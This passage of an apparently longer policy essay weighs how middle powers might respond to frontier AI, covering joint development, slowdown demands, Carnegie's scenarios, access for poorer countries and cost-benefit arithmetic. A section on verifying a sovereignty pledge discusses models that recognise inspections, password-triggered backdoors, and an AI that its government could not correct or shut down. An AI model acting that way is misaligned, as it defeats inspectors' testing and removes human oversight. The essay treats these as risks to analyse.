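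Leicht thinks a model slightly behind the frontier would not solve the problem, because it would be little use if the best models were withheld, and a country could buy the best models if they were for sale. This reasoning leaves out temporary cut-offs. The June cut-off lasted 19 days, which is long enough to need a fallback but too short to justify spending $500 billion. Leicht himself recommends such a fallback in *Import Imperatives*.

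For catastrophic risk, the project's effect on the race matters more than its price. Leicht criticises safety advocates who hesitate to support European computing because it might add another competitor, but his plan gives them some reason to worry. If a project is worthless unless it reaches the frontier, its managers will find it hard to stop after a bad safety test. They would also hire American researchers partly for their knowledge of their old employers' methods, which would spread those methods. The coercion shield relies on American officials dismissing the project as a failure. If the project began to succeed, those officials might push American developers to move faster.

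A joint developer could also reduce the danger. Its governments could decide which tests it had to pass and offer to slow down if others did the same, which Norway can't offer today. Its 3 million chips would also be unavailable to other developers, at least while chips were scarce.

Invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose there are six frontier developers and each has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Adding a seventh that is equally careful raises the total risk:

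1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 5.9% with six developers

1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 6.8% with seven

To bring the total risk back to 5.9 percent, the newcomer would have to cut the risk from each of the seven developers by about 14 percent, to 0.86 percent. If it instead made everyone hurry and each developer's risk rose to 1.2 percent, the total would be about 8.1 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but a joint developer that simply copied the American ones would make a catastrophe more likely.

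### Asking for a slowdown, or for AI that refuses

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, doubts that middle powers could catch up, so it does not recommend that they build a joint model. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and the United States to become overwhelmingly powerful as a result. It proposes a two-stage plan for countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea.

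In the first, they would keep as much economic and military influence as possible. They would host data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in AI companies, and help the United States compete with China. They would also have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refused them access. One of the more extreme ideas is to give allies a way to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

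The second stage applies if the United States is about to dominate everyone anyway. Middle powers would demand a pause or slowdown. Since that might fail and would only postpone the problem, they would also demand that superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought thinks the United States might accept, because it could still become as rich as it liked and would gain allies who cooperated and did not threaten its data centres.

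Inspectors could check a slowdown by counting chips and reading computing logs, with all the gaps that such inspections have. The promise about sovereignty is much harder to check. They could start by reading the model's specification, the document in which a developer sets out how the model should behave. Then they would have to find out whether the model follows it, for instance by ordering it to plan an invasion and seeing whether it refuses. If it refuses in all of n independent tests, a common rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

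highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 refusals, the model might still obey one such order in a thousand. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real orders, but the model might recognise an inspection. Someone could also have trained it to obey only after a secret password. If the password were ten random letters, there would be 26^10, or about 141 trillion, possibilities, so inspectors would almost certainly never guess it.

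If they could rule all that out, they could use a digital fingerprint of the approved model to confirm that it was running in a particular data centre. But they would also have to show that the American armed forces had no other model without the restriction, and that nobody could retrain the approved one, switch it off or build a stronger one. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war, because the answer depends on people, weapons and other AI models as well as on the model's training.

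A promise could bind the United States only if the US government were unable to change or shut down the AI, however hard it tried. That is very close to the usual definition of loss of control. To gain protection from American domination, middle powers would be accepting one of the catastrophes they most want to avoid, and they would have to trust that the AI's other goals were harmless. Forethought itself says the arrangement would require an irrevocable transfer of power that Americans might consider insane.

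Forethought's smaller requests are more sensible. Middle powers could ask to see the specifications of models that the US government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Washington could change a specification the next day, but an ally that had seen the old one could at least compare it with the new one. Forethought wants governments to begin now because it expects their influence to shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

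### Four possible futures

The best policy depends partly on how the technology develops. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) build four scenarios in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. The scenarios differ in how fast frontier models improve and how far ahead those models are of open-weight or other cheap models, a lead the paper calls the "frontier premium".

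In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies lead, rivals can't copy their models, and American export controls keep China short of chips. The US government has the power and the motive to decide who may use the best models. Judging by their names, Tiered Access has slower progress and a large gap, Transform or Die has fast progress and a small gap, and Adopt for Advantage has slow progress and a small gap.

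Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that controlling a supply-chain bottleneck is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI most threatens a middle power's economic and political standing. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to gather information, keep their options open and hedge against the worst outcomes. They also warn against waiting too long, and cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a successful bet.

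Leicht is also a fellow at Carnegie and has written a report with Winter-Levy, so their shared interest in bottlenecks is not independent confirmation. A government worried mainly about catastrophe needs to ask different questions about each scenario, because a policy that protects a country's exports may not protect its people from a pathogen.

| Policy | If cheap models stay close to the frontier | If the best models pull far ahead |
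|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain leverage | Less to bargain for, but still useful in talks about limits | Most valuable, and most likely to provoke retaliation |
| Access agreements | Less necessary | Very valuable, but the supplier can withdraw access |
| Joint frontier model | Poor value | The only full substitute, and the hardest to build |
| Patching, backups and disease surveillance | Urgent, because any attacker has a strong model | Still useful against accidents, stray agents and stolen models |
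| Skilled testers | Can study open-weight models freely | Need a developer's cooperation |

*The table applies the paper's two questions to catastrophic risk. The judgements in it are not the paper's own.*

Basic defences and a competent testing team look useful in both columns, so a country can start on them without knowing which scenario will occur. A joint model is the least robust choice because it makes sense only if the gap is large and the American government is unreliable.

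The fast scenarios make everything more urgent, and the gap is harder to judge than it first seems. The shorter lag that AISI measured for open-weight models in 2026 sounds like a shrinking gap, but the frontier was also moving faster. Dividing the lag in months by AISI's doubling time for the length of cyber tasks gives the number of doublings between open and closed models, and so the gap in capability:

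2025: 2^(6/8) to 2^(10/8), or about 1.7 to 2.4 times

2026: 2^(4/4.7) to 2^(7/4.7), or about 1.8 to 2.8 times

The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about two or three times as long as the best open ones, a gap no smaller than the year before. The calculation is rough because it combines two studies that used different tests, and it covers only cyber skills. Still, it suggests that a government shouldn't assume the gap will be small just because open-weight models arrive sooner.

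### Access and development in poorer countries

Most of this debate is among advisers to rich countries. A government with too few doctors and teachers may worry more about getting AI late than about the dangers of AI itself. *Digital swing states*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, has warned of a "Second Great Divergence", in which some nations fall far behind as others did during the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who wants to slow frontier models has to consider this risk, because a delay that prevents an accident might also delay a cheap diagnostic tool for a clinic in rural Peru.

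Kazakhstan shows how a government with limited influence may put access and investment first. Business Standard reports that it joined Pax Silica and three weeks later became a founding member of China's organisation. It has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and it also attracts Chinese companies. "Everyone is hedging", said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat. American pressure for exclusive loyalty may soon make hedging harder.

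Access can also create dangers. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a hypothetical Latin American city whose police come to rely on a foreign vendor's software. When citizens ask how often the software accuses the wrong people, the vendor treats the code as a trade secret, and officials who object risk losing finance, technical support and updates. A poor country might knowingly accept those terms because it may otherwise have no modern system.

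Catastrophic risk can still matter to poor countries that put development first. They have fewer hospital beds and weaker disease surveillance, so an engineered epidemic could kill a larger share of their people. But the argument for development explains why a health minister might refuse to pay for a distant and uncertain reduction in that risk when children need vaccines this year. Rich countries that want these governments in a coalition would probably have to offer affordable access and pay for most of the testing.

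### How much of the benefit a country counts

Economists would recognise the prevention of a global catastrophe as a public good: everyone benefits, including people who paid nothing. A simple calculation shows how badly this weakens a national government's incentive. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. For a country of 27 million people, about the size of Australia, the expected gain is

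27,000,000 × 0.0001 = 2,700 lives

For the world's 8.2 billion people it is

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 lives

A government that considers only its own citizens counts about one three-hundredth of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe, so it may reject a policy whose worldwide benefits far exceed its cost. But it counts nearly all the benefit of a backup system for its own hospitals. Governments will therefore tend to favour spending on resilience, even where prevention would save more people.

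A coalition changes this in two ways. First, its members can count lives saved in each other's countries. But the 20 countries in the September call have about 490 million people, who would account for only 49,000 of the 820,000 expected lives saved, or 6 percent.

Sharing the cost between countries makes a bigger difference. Suppose the policy takes money that could otherwise save 10,000 lives in hospitals. A country of 27 million that paid for it alone would give up those 10,000 lives to save an expected 2,700. If ten such countries split the bill equally, each would give up 1,000 lives to save the same 2,700, so the policy would be worthwhile for all of them. Each would still do better by letting the other nine pay. The agreement therefore holds only if each member believes the others would stop paying if it did, because leaving would then save 1,000 of its people but lose an expected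 2,700.

The same method puts a number on the health minister's objection. Assume that $10 million of vaccines saves one life for every $5,000, or 2,000 lives. For Peru's 34 million people to gain as much from spending the money on AI diplomacy, the diplomacy would have to reduce the chance of extinction by

2,000 / 34,000,000 ≈ 0.006 percentage points

If Peru counted the benefits to everyone in the world, a reduction of about 0.00002 points would be enough. That is a much smaller reduction, but nobody knows whether Peruvian diplomacy could achieve even that.

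All these results depend on how much influence a policy has, and nobody has measured it. The 0.01 points in the example is an assumption. If the true effect is a hundred times smaller, the country of 27 million gains 27 expected lives instead of 2,700. If Leicht is right that foreign pressure makes American politicians reject safety rules, the effect could even be negative. With a 55 percent chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 points and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected gain for that country falls to

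(0.55 − 0.45) × 2,700 = 270 lives

Counting the effects on foreigners multiplies a policy's estimated benefit or harm by about 300. So it can't settle the argument between Leicht and the coalition's supporters, who disagree mainly about whether outside pressure reduces the danger at all.

Researchers could collect some evidence on this by recording what foreign governments asked of developers, which requests were followed by a change in training or release, and whether the company had already planned that change. But even if a developer delayed a dangerous model because Norway asked it to, nobody could say how likely a catastrophe would have been without the delay.
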